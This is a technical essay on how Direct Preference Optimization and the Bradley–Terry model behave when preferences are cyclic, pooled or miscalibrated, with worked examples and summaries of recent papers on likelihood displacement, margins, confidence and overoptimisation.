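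Preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. For example, people might compare a recipe, the same recipe with a typing error, and a different recipe. They might split evenly between the different recipe and either version of the first, while 95% prefer the correct version to the one with the error. The two even splits imply equal rewards for all three responses, but equal rewards would predict an even split between the two versions as well. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit predicts that 79% prefer the correct version to the one with the error, instead of 95%, and that 66% prefer it to the different recipe, instead of 50%.

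Bradley–Terry treats an annotator's biases towards different responses as independent. This assumption fails when the responses are two versions of the same recipe. Anyone who likes the recipe likes both versions, so the biases towards them nearly cancel. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* cites a similar finding by Bertrand and colleagues, who report that real-world games are transitive but not additive.

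### The logistic link

If annotators' bias differences followed a standard Gaussian distribution instead of a logistic one, the result would be Thurstone's model from 1927. The two models imply different reward differences for the same preference:

| Preference | Logistic reward difference | Gaussian reward difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.84 | 1.65 |
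| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 |

The ratio barely changes for preference probabilities up to 80%, and a developer can compensate for a constant ratio by changing β. As the probability approaches 100%, the logistic model implies increasingly large differences by comparison, so the choice of link function matters most for nearly unanimous pairs.

The right link is hard to determine from preference data. If 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₂ and 80% prefer y₂ to y₃, the logistic model predicts that 94.1% prefer y₁ to y₃ and the Gaussian model predicts 95.4%. Distinguishing the two models would take more than a thousand labels for that one pair, even if the other two percentages were known exactly. Sun and colleagues justify the logistic choice by its mathematical convenience and better empirical fit, but the studies they cite for this are about rating players in games.

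### The same noise for every prompt

Annotators probably agree more on a factual question than on a vague request for a poem, even when the better answer leads by the same amount in quality. Zhang and colleagues' finding that underspecified prompts cause disagreement supports this. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale q, so that

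p = σ((r₁ − r₂)/q).

In the previous section, β could absorb the noise scale s because s was the same for the whole dataset. If the scale varies between prompts, no single β can absorb it.

Binary labels can't identify the noise scale q, just as they couldn't identify s, because they determine only the reward difference divided by q. An 80% preference could come from a reward difference of 0.69 with q = 0.5, 1.39 with q = 1, or 2.77 with q = 2. DPO's best margin is 1.39 in all three cases, which means a log-ratio gap of 13.9 at β = 0.1. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a developer who knew the true rewards would want gaps of 6.9, 13.9 and 27.7, respectively.

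Khorasani and colleagues use annotators' ratings of how strong each preference is. To score a comparison, their loss takes the difference between the two responses' rewards, subtracts a threshold that rises with the rated strength, and divides the result by a parameter q. They prove under what conditions q could be determined if the thresholds are known. Suppose y₁ beat y₂, y₂ beat y₃ and y₁ beat y₃. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards. If all three thresholds are 1, this leaves −1/q, which determines q. If the thresholds are 1, 1 and 2, it leaves zero for every value of q, so q can't be determined. A single comparison never determines q, and most prompts in their training data have only one pair of responses.

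They therefore use a small network to estimate q from features of the prompt, so that similar prompts share information. To fit the network, they train five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, then compare each policy's margins on the remaining fifth with the thresholds. The network's output stays between 0.5 and 2.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 and used a Skywork reward model to compare its answers with those of a DPO-trained version of the same model. The table shows the win rates on 800 prompts, counting ties as half a win. Length normalisation divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response.

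| Method | Same q for all prompts | Learned q |
|---|---|---|
| Strength thresholds | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Strength thresholds and length normalisation | 56.6% | 65.3% |

The learned scale raised the win rate by about 9 points with length normalisation but only 1 without it, and each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, without length normalisation, the fitted scales can differ between prompts just because response lengths vary more for some prompts than for others, which may explain the smaller gain. With a 1-billion-parameter model, however, the learned scale added 5 points without length normalisation.

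On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 17.8% for the same method with a constant scale and 16.4% for DPO. The main HelpSteer3 runs all used one random seed, and Khorasani and colleagues did not exhaustively retune the competing methods. They also don't claim that the fitted scale measures annotator noise, because other errors in the auxiliary policies' margins can also affect it. The results therefore give stronger support for adjusting the loss by prompt than for this explanation of why people disagree.

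### Annotators who can be pooled

Suppose 60% of people are certain that y₁ is better and 40% are certain that y₂ is. The pooled preference for y₁ is 0.6, so DPO's best margin is 0.41, the same as if every person chose y₁ 60% of the time. Training on the first group alone would push the margin towards +∞, and training on the second alone would push it towards −∞. At β = 0.1, the pooled margin multiplies the reference model's odds of y₁ over y₂ by 58, which is still a large shift towards the majority's choice.

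Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when every group satisfies it. If half the population gives three responses rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and the other half is indifferent, the second response beats the first in 69% of pooled comparisons, and the third beats the second in 69%. Each of those rates corresponds to log-odds of 0.80. Under Bradley–Terry, the third should therefore beat the first with log-odds of 1.60, or 83% of the time, but it does so only 74% of the time.

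Even an unlimited number of pairwise labels from anonymous annotators can't reveal such groups. A population in which half the people rank three responses a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a splits evenly on every pair. So does a population in which all six possible rankings are equally common. Asking each person to rank all three responses would distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites Qin and colleagues, who show more generally that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses.

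In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat annotator identity as one case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Other cases are the day of the week, momentary lapses of judgement and the instructions that annotators were following. They prove that, if all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count.

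The reason lies in the derivative of the loss. At the minimum, changing the reward of any one response a does not change the loss to first order, which requires

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. The left side is the number of wins that the fit predicts for a when it meets each response once, and the right side is the number in the data. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so its left side is larger. Its right side must be larger too. The order of the rewards is therefore the order of the average win rates, whether or not any single reward explains the preferences. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, so that a minimum always exists.)

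This order can differ from the one that would benefit people most. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant used mostly by people from high-income families, who would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but only 20% of users prefer it, so its best margin is −1.39. At β = 0.1, this margin lowers the odds of mentioning the grant by a factor of about a million.

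A Bradley–Terry fit may not give the highest reward to a response that most people prefer to each alternative. Suppose 51% of people prefer a to b, 51% prefer a to c, and 99% prefer b to c. The fit gives b the highest reward because its average win rate is 74%, compared with 51% for a. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context. They also show that the fit does rank responses by average utility if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response and the noise meets a mild further condition.

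They also measured the effect of hidden context in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Annotators labelled half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the data used to train a reward model on both halves doesn't show which instruction applied. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also trained models that predict a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. For these models, r² is the share of the variation in utility that the response explains, and the rest comes from hidden context.

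| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

Pooling the two kinds of label lowered r² sharply, as the theory predicts. The absolute values are less informative, since a second way of representing the range gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three datasets. With the second method, ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate of their utility reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. These experiments used separate reward models, but DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry loss and would pool the labels in the same way.

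### Which pairs the data compare

If Bradley–Terry holds, comparing one pair more often than another makes the reward estimates more precise but doesn't change the values they converge to. If it fails, pairs with more comparisons have more influence on the fitted rewards. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each 90% of the time. If eight of every ten comparisons are between a and b, and the other two pairs get one each, the best fit predicts 83% for a over b, but only 31% for b over c and 31% for c over a. It ranks the responses a, c, b. If the eight comparisons are between b and c instead, the ranking becomes b, a, c, even though people's preferences are the same.

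The Borda result also depends on how the response pairs are sampled. If the developer draws both responses independently from one model, a response's rank depends on its average win rate against that model's responses. Generating the pairs with a different model can therefore change which response gets the highest reward.

A separate reward model would not avoid these problems. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO on the assumption that Bradley–Terry holds, but Azar and colleagues prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when it doesn't hold. Let r be the reward that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, and let π_r be the policy that RLHF would derive from it. The DPO loss of π_r equals the Bradley–Terry loss of r. If another policy had a lower DPO loss, its implicit reward would have a lower Bradley–Terry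 loss than r, which is impossible. The proof requires that the policy can represent any reward and that the best reward is finite, which it isn't if, for example, one response wins every comparison.

The same paper includes an experiment with four responses whose preferences contain a cycle. The table shows the preferences as printed in the paper, each row's average (including the 0.5 for a response against itself), and the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit these preferences when every pair is equally common. The rewards are relative to that of y₂.

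| | Over y₁ | Over y₂ | Over y₃ | Over y₄ | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.37 |

Azar and colleagues report that, at β = 0.1, IPO favours y₄ and DPO favours y₁, because y₁'s 99% win rate against y₂ skews the result towards y₁. The printed preferences don't support this, because y₄ has the highest average win rate and the highest fitted reward. With the experiment's uniform reference model, DPO's optimal policy should therefore produce y₄ about 5,000 times as often as y₁. IPO maximises the average win rate minus a KL penalty, so under these conditions both methods should favour y₄.

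Their explanation would make sense if DPO's reward were the average of a response's log-odds, since near-certain wins have very large log-odds. But DPO's reward equals that average, up to a constant, only when Bradley–Terry holds, and y₄ has the higher average anyway, at 0.82 to y₁'s 0.60. In the actual fit, even a certain win over y₂ would raise y₁'s average win probability to no more than 0.50. y₁ would draw level with y₄ only if y₁ and y₂ were compared about 22 times as often as each of the other pairs. The printed table may contain an error, or the experiment may have sampled the pairs very unevenly.

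### Policies that cannot express the reward

DPO can fail in a similar way even when people's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops the assumption that the policy can represent any reward. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response combinations, so its implicit reward can match only some reward functions. DPO then finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons.

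In their example, the responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so y₂ is the best. The reference model gives each a probability of one-third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely, and the implicit reward margin of y₁ over y₂ is always twice that of y₁ over y₃.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. People prefer y₁ to y₃ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward margin of 1, so training raises θ until the implicit reward has the same margin. The implicit margin of y₁ over y₂ is then 2, which predicts that people prefer y₁ to y₂ 88% of the time, when they actually do so 27% of the time. With β = 1, the policy writes y₁ 67% of the time and y₂, the best response, only 9% of the time. Training lowers its average reward from 2 to 1.85.

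Equal numbers of all three comparisons would have moved θ in the right direction. The policy would then produce y₂ 48% of the time, and its average reward would be 2.17. If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal begins when y₁ and y₃ are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as either other pair. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid the reversal for any mix of pairs, because it adjusts θ to raise the average reward directly. DPO and RLHF no longer share an optimum because this policy can't represent every reward.

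Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data to account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. A penalty restricts these numbers to adjustments that would not change which policy is optimal under RLHF, at least for small changes from the reference model. In the example, the penalty forces the adjustments for y₁ and y₂ to be equal. Adding 1.5 to both, with a margin of −1 for y₁ over y₂, then reproduces all the true reward differences. That margin has the right sign, and it doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses.

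Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller after training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, at 46.6% against 52.0%. These gains fit the theory but don't confirm it, because AuxDPO's extra variables also let the loss account for an odd or mistaken label without changing the policy, which could help even if the policy were flexible enough. The theory is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model.

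### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend Bradley–Terry by arguing that a reward model often only has to rank responses correctly. If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, applying any increasing transformation to the rewards doesn't change which answer is kept. They assume that a single true utility exists and that annotators are more likely to choose the better response when the difference in utility is larger. The logistic and Gaussian links both satisfy the second assumption, as do many others.

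The Borda result strengthens the case for the Bradley–Terry model. If one true reward exists and preferences rise with the difference in reward, a better response does better against every opponent, so it has a higher average win rate. When the data compare all pairs equally often, it also gets a higher fitted reward, even if the link isn't logistic. A wrong link then distorts the size of the rewards but not their order. Cycles and hidden groups are more serious, because this defence assumes that a correct order exists.

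A correct ordering is enough when a developer uses DPO's implicit reward only to rank responses, for example to filter data or choose among samples. In theory, it is also enough when β is so small that the optimal policy almost always produces the top response. Otherwise, the policy also depends on the size of the reward differences. Tripling every reward doesn't change which of 16 answers ranks first, but for an 80% preference at β = 0.1, it raises the factor by which DPO multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other from about 10⁶ to about 10¹⁸.

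A margin can have the right sign and still be too small to change which response is more likely under the policy. In the earlier example with log-probabilities of −46 and −40, the margin has to exceed 0.6 at β = 0.1.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss approaches the true reward differences as the data grow, provided that the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the true reward is smooth. But their error bound implies that the estimated difference is least reliable when one response is strongly preferred, because an error in the predicted preference p produces an error in the reward difference roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. Predicting 79% instead of 80% changes the reward difference by 0.06. Predicting 98% instead of 99% changes it by 0.70, which at β = 0.1 changes the policy's odds by a factor of about 1,100. They recommend comparing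 responses whose rewards are fairly close, where this multiplier is smallest.

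## What does a large margin say about the trained model?

The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it doesn't determine the value of either one. In the running example, the reference model gives the two responses log-probabilities of −46 and −40, and β is 0.1. Each of the policies below has a log-ratio gap of 14 and therefore a margin of 1.4, which is about right for a pair in which 80% of people prefer the first response.

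| | First response (y₁) | Change | Second response (y₂) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −36 | +10 | −44 | −4 |
| Policy B | −46 | 0 | −54 | −14 |
| Policy C | −66 | −20 | −74 | −34 |

The DPO loss is 0.22 in every row. Policy A is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred response, while policy C is about 500 million times less likely than the reference model to write it. Both responses have become less likely under policy C. Since probabilities sum to 1, some other responses have become more likely, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on which ones.

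### Policies that approach the lowest loss

Fisch and colleagues worked out the extreme case in the setting described earlier, where every pair is separate and has one label, so the best log-ratio gap is infinite. They show in a corollary that if the reference model also gives every response some probability, then for a policy to approach the lowest loss, the total probability of all the rejected responses must go to zero, and every preferred response must keep a probability above zero, however small.

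Suppose there are only five possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.2. In the data, y₁ beat y₂ and y₃ beat y₄, while y₅ appears in no pair.

| | y₁ and y₃ (each) | y₂ and y₄ (each) | y₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ | practically 0 |
| Policy E | 0.001 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.998 |

Under both policies, each preferred response is 10²⁷ times as likely as the rejected response in its pair, so the margins are 6.2 and the loss is 0.002. But policy E almost always generates a response that nobody has judged.

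Training doesn't necessarily find such a policy. With one parameter per response, a gradient step on a single record raises the preferred response's parameter, lowers the rejected response's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. The preferred response's probability therefore rises at every step. This fits the earlier experiment with three responses, where DPO ended up always choosing the top one. A preferred response can lose probability during training on its own pair only if responses share parameters, as they do in a language model.

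Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words policy, in which a word's probability doesn't depend on the words before it. They prove that DPO steadily lowers an upper limit on the preferred response's probability. The probability moves to strings that repeat the word whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected one.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has four equally likely words and people prefer "yes it is" to "no it is". Training raises the parameter for "yes" and lowers the one for "no", but it doesn't change the parameters for "it" and "is", which both responses contain. The table gives the probability of each three-word string at β = 0.1.

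| Gap Δ | Margin m | "yes it is" | "no it is" | "yes yes yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 90% |
| 13.9 | 1.39 | 0.0001% | practically 0 | 99.4% |

The probability of the preferred response rises slightly at first and then collapses. By the time the margin reaches 1.39, the correct value for an 80% preference, the policy almost always writes "yes yes yes", so a correct finite margin would not have prevented the collapse. A real language model predicts each word from the words before it, which limits the effect, but training on one response still changes the probabilities of others.

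### Likelihood displacement

Preferred responses can lose probability in real language models too. Pal and colleagues reported this in 2024, and Razin and colleagues investigated it the same year under the name likelihood displacement. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), when a 410-million-parameter Pythia model was trained on Anthropic's preference data, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them grew.

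Papers use the term "displacement" differently. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses it only when both probabilities tend to zero. *ACPO* (2026) uses it for a vision-language model that finished DPO training with an implicit reward of about +2 for preferred responses and −25 for rejected ones. The reward for preferred responses had been higher earlier in training, but +2 means the policy still gives them more probability than the reference model does, so this case is much milder than policy C.

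Part of the explanation is how a softmax responds when training lowers a token's probability. Suppose a model gives three next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a gradient step lowers the log-probability of the last one. That token's score (logit) falls by 0.9 times the step size, while the other two scores rise by 0.6 and 0.3 times the step size, in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are 71%, 26% and 3%. The most likely token has gained probability, and the middle token has lost some even though it didn't appear in the training example.

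At the first token where two responses differ, the model predicts both continuations from the same text, so these side effects cancel. After that token the contexts differ, and the effects no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland call the result the squeezing effect. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) summarises their finding that gradients from rejected responses dominate DPO and concentrate probability on the most likely token at each position.

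Displacement is harmless when probability moves from one good answer to another that says the same thing. Razin and colleagues found it harmful when the probability went to responses with the opposite meaning. For instance, if both responses in a pair refuse a dangerous request in similar words, the probability they lose might go to answers that comply. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several groups attribute much of the displacement to pairs with similar responses, though they measure similarity differently. The same paper connects displacement to DPO's tendency to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

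### A margin that came almost entirely from one side

Yuan measured how much each response contributes to the margin. The experiment used Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 549 synthetic pairs about financial filings with β = 0.5 and eight random seeds. In most pairs, the rejected response was a shortened version of the preferred one with the numbers and dates removed. In the rest, the rejected response called the wrong software tool.

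The margin reached about 7, and at least 96% of it came from the rejected responses. The preferred responses kept almost exactly the probability the reference model gave them. Yuan's implicit reward uses the average log-probability per token, so a margin of 7 at β = 0.5 means an average gap of 14 per token. The policy had made the rejected text about 1.2 million times less likely per token, on a geometric average.

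The loss here combined DPO with a supervised term that rewarded a high probability for the preferred response. That term probably explains why the probability of the preferred responses held steady. Without it, their probability might have fallen too, so we can't apply the 96% figure to DPO in general.

The margin also depended on the numerical format. Yuan trained small adapter weights on top of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. When the same adapters ran on the uncompressed 16-bit model with the same data, the margin was about 3 instead of 7. Those margins correspond to predicted preference probabilities of 95% and 99.9%.

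Yuan then tested the policy on three tasks. Accuracy at extracting details from a filing barely changed, and accuracy at writing tool calls fell by 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 30 points on a routing task, where the model had to answer with one of five labels.

| Point in training | Average margin | Routing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 93.8% |
| First checkpoint past margin 1 | 1.1 | 81.6% |
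| First checkpoint past margin 3 | 3.1 | 58.7% |
| First checkpoint past margin 5 | 5.1 | 62.6% |
| End | 6.7 | 63.6% |

Most of the accuracy loss came before the margin passed 3. Accuracy recovered slightly while the margin more than doubled, so the margin was a poor measure of the harm. The probability of each token in the correct labels also fell to about 23% of its former value (geometric mean), although the preference data contained no routing examples. Yuan doesn't attribute the loss of accuracy to the rejected responses, because the experiment had no run without the supervised term.

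### Does the policy prefer the winning response?

As in the running example, a policy with a positive margin can still be more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one if the reference model favoured the rejected response more strongly than the policy does.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, turn this into a condition on the reference model. Let the reference gap be log π_ref(y₁|x) − log π_ref(y₂|x), where people prefer y₁. The best RLHF policy has a corresponding gap of

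reference gap + (r₁ − r₂)/β,

where r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards. The best policy fails to favour y₁ whenever the reference gap is at or below −(r₁ − r₂)/β. In the running example the reference gap is −6. With an 80% preference, the second term is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 2.8 at β = 0.5, so the condition for failure holds only at the larger β.

DPO and RLHF can pursue the same objective even if some pairs in the data meet this condition, though Yang and colleagues conclude that they cannot. With unlimited labels and a flexible policy, the two methods have the same best policy, whether its gap is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues note in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds for either sign. The difference they describe, in which DPO pushes the gap to infinity and RLHF stops at a finite value, comes from having a single label per pair and arises whether or not the pair meets their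 condition.

They also argue that DPO's gradient fades before the policy starts to favour the preferred response. How much it fades depends on the reference gap. With β = 0.1 and a gap of −6, the weight on the record has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.35 at the crossing point, where the policy finds both responses equally likely. With a gap of −47, the margin at that point is 4.7 and the weight is 0.009, so training could easily stop before the policy gets there.

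Gaps of that size are common. Yang and colleagues found that the reference gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 46.7 on a version of UltraFeedback. At β = 0.1, 45.5% of pairs met the condition for failure, even though the model had already been instruction-tuned. Part of this spread is probably due to length, since a longer response usually has a lower total log-probability.

The 45.5% figure depends on the scale of the reward scores. The average value of (r₁ − r₂)/β was 0.20, which implies a reward difference of 0.02 and a preference of 50.5%. Such a small difference more likely reflects scores on a different scale from the Bradley–Terry log-odds than a dataset made up of near-ties. If every pair instead had an 80% preference, and the reference gaps follow a normal distribution, about 34% of pairs would still meet the condition. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but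 a policy could have the correct margin on every pair and still favour the wrong response in many of them.

Yang and colleagues also made the reference model worse by training it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The share of pairs meeting the condition rose to 53%, 57% and 60%. DPO policies trained from these models had length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2. But training on rejected responses lowers a model's quality directly, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the condition.

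### Margins on new pairs

Developers can also use the implicit reward to rank responses outside the training data. In Yuan's experiment, the average margin was 6.98 on held-out pairs and 7.12 on training pairs, so what the policy had learned about good and bad responses generalized beyond the training pairs. But the pairs were synthetic, their good and bad responses were easy to tell apart, and the held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs.

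The implicit reward tends to do worse than a separate reward model on data that differs from the training data. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that it generalised significantly worse to such data, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) starts from the observation that implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones. The 2025 paper treats this as a separate question from whether DPO or RLHF trains the better policy, since a model can rank responses poorly and still write good ones.

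One plausible reason is that the implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. Two paraphrases of an answer use different tokens, and training may have raised the probabilities of one set but not the other. A typical explicit reward model computes a single score from its representation of the whole response, which can be similar for both paraphrases.

Keeping up the preferred response's probability may make the implicit reward less accurate at ranking pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how often length-normalised implicit rewards ranked pairs correctly, on UltraFeedback and on two datasets the models had not trained on. Accuracy dropped more than with other methods for DPO with an added supervised term and for DPOP, a variant that penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability. Longer training can also hurt, as the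 earlier experiment with a second epoch showed.

### Do the predicted preferences match how often people agree?

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin m, while the predicted preference σ(m) also depends on its size. The prediction is calibrated if people choose the first response in 80% of the comparisons where σ(m) is 0.8, and likewise for other values. Suppose that in each pair, 80% of people prefer the same response, and a policy always ranks that response higher. The policy predicts 80% of held-out labels correctly whatever the size of its margins, but its loss is 0.50 if the margins are all 1.39 and 2.0 if they are all 10.

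Several results already described suggest that σ(m) is often badly calibrated. The DPO policy that Chen and colleagues trained only on clear pairs made near-certain predictions about ties. In Kruzhilov's sweep, the average predicted preference on the same held-out pairs varied greatly with β, so the predictions can't all match how often people agreed. Yuan's change of numerical format had a similar effect without any change in training.

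A developer who wants probabilities from the implicit reward can rescale it after training. The usual method multiplies every margin by one constant, chosen to minimize loss on held-out labels. In the example with margins of 10, the constant would be 0.139. Rescaling corrects overconfidence that is the same everywhere, but it can't distinguish a near-tie from a clear preference if both have the same margin. It also leaves the policy unchanged, so any probability that training has moved elsewhere stays there.

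### Confidence in factual answers

Calibration can also refer to a model's answers. A model is overconfident in this sense if it gives a high probability to answers that are often wrong. This probability differs from σ(m), which compares two responses, and a model can be well calibrated in one sense but poorly calibrated in the other.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) links a large margin to the model's certainty with a theorem and a set of experiments. The theorem concerns a preference pair about a fact that the reference model doesn't know, so both responses start with similarly low probabilities. As explained earlier, the DPO loss keeps pushing the log-ratio gap upwards. Huang and colleagues argue that the model, lacking the relevant knowledge, widens this gap by scaling up the scores (logits) in its final layer. The difference between its two highest token scores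 would then grow without limit, and the model would become certain of its answer.

The first step applies to any pair with one label, whether or not the reference model knows the fact. The second step also needs the premise about how the model widens the gap. Suppose 1,000 names are equally likely answers, and training drives the probability of one rejected name to zero while leaving the other 999 equally likely. The log-ratio gap between any of those names and the rejected one is infinite, but the model is about as unsure as before, and its two highest-scoring tokens are still tied.

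Huang and colleagues asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions, and counted wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. The base models made between 38 and 104 of these confident errors. The tuned models made between 560 and 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many as their base versions. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but with plain prompts three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions. These comparisons cover everything developers did to the models after pre-training, so they can't show how much DPO contributed.

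A more direct test used a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO for ten epochs. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors. The logit gap in the table is the difference between the logits of the two highest-scoring tokens, not the margin.

| Epoch | Logit gap | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 1,630 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 3.92 | 1,890 | 46.8% |
| 5 | 4.12 | 2,045 | 45.8% |
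| 8 | 4.38 | 2,409 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 4.51 | 2,137 | 42.9% |

One epoch, a common length for DPO training, made almost no difference. Confident errors rose by about half by the eighth epoch and then fell again, even though the logit gap was still growing. A model trained for eight epochs with a loss that capped the margin made only 1,559 confident errors. This supports a link between margins and overconfidence, but a cap also stops training on any pair that reaches it, so the benefit may come from less training overall. The logit gap also didn't keep growing in every model. On Qwen3-8B, it stayed at about 2.2.

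In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for 1,600 steps on seven tasks, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning with the same data, and found a mixed effect. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
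|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

DPO made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the largest drop on grade-school mathematics, from 0.773 to 0.629. But it reduced the calibration error, so the general claim by Xie and colleagues that DPO makes confidence less reliable holds for only one of the two measures. They attribute the reduction to higher accuracy. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger evidence against DPO, because both methods reached a similar accuracy and only supervised fine-tuning brought confidence close to that accuracy.

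### Quality peaks as the policy moves further

In RLHF, overoptimisation means that a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its real quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declined. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 for methods that train without a separate reward model, including DPO.

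This can happen even when the margin on the compared pair is correct. Suppose there are three possible responses, which the reference model generates 50%, 49% and 1% of the time, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The data include comparisons of only the first two. The implicit reward is correct for both of those, but it is 2 for the third instead of −2. Lowering β moves the policy further from the reference model.

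| β | KL divergence | Average implicit reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 2.01 | 1.51 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | 4.58 | 2.00 | −1.99 |

The policy first moves towards the second response, which is the best, so the policy's true reward rises. As it moves further, the error on the rare third response begins to dominate. The margin between the first two responses stays at its correct value of 1, so checking margins on pairs like those in the data would not reveal the problem.

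*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes these humped curves as common across this family of methods. It cites Gorbatovski and colleagues, who explain them by the curvature of the loss. The second derivative with respect to m falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the margin is large, the loss is almost flat, so it does little to stop training on other pairs from moving the policy.

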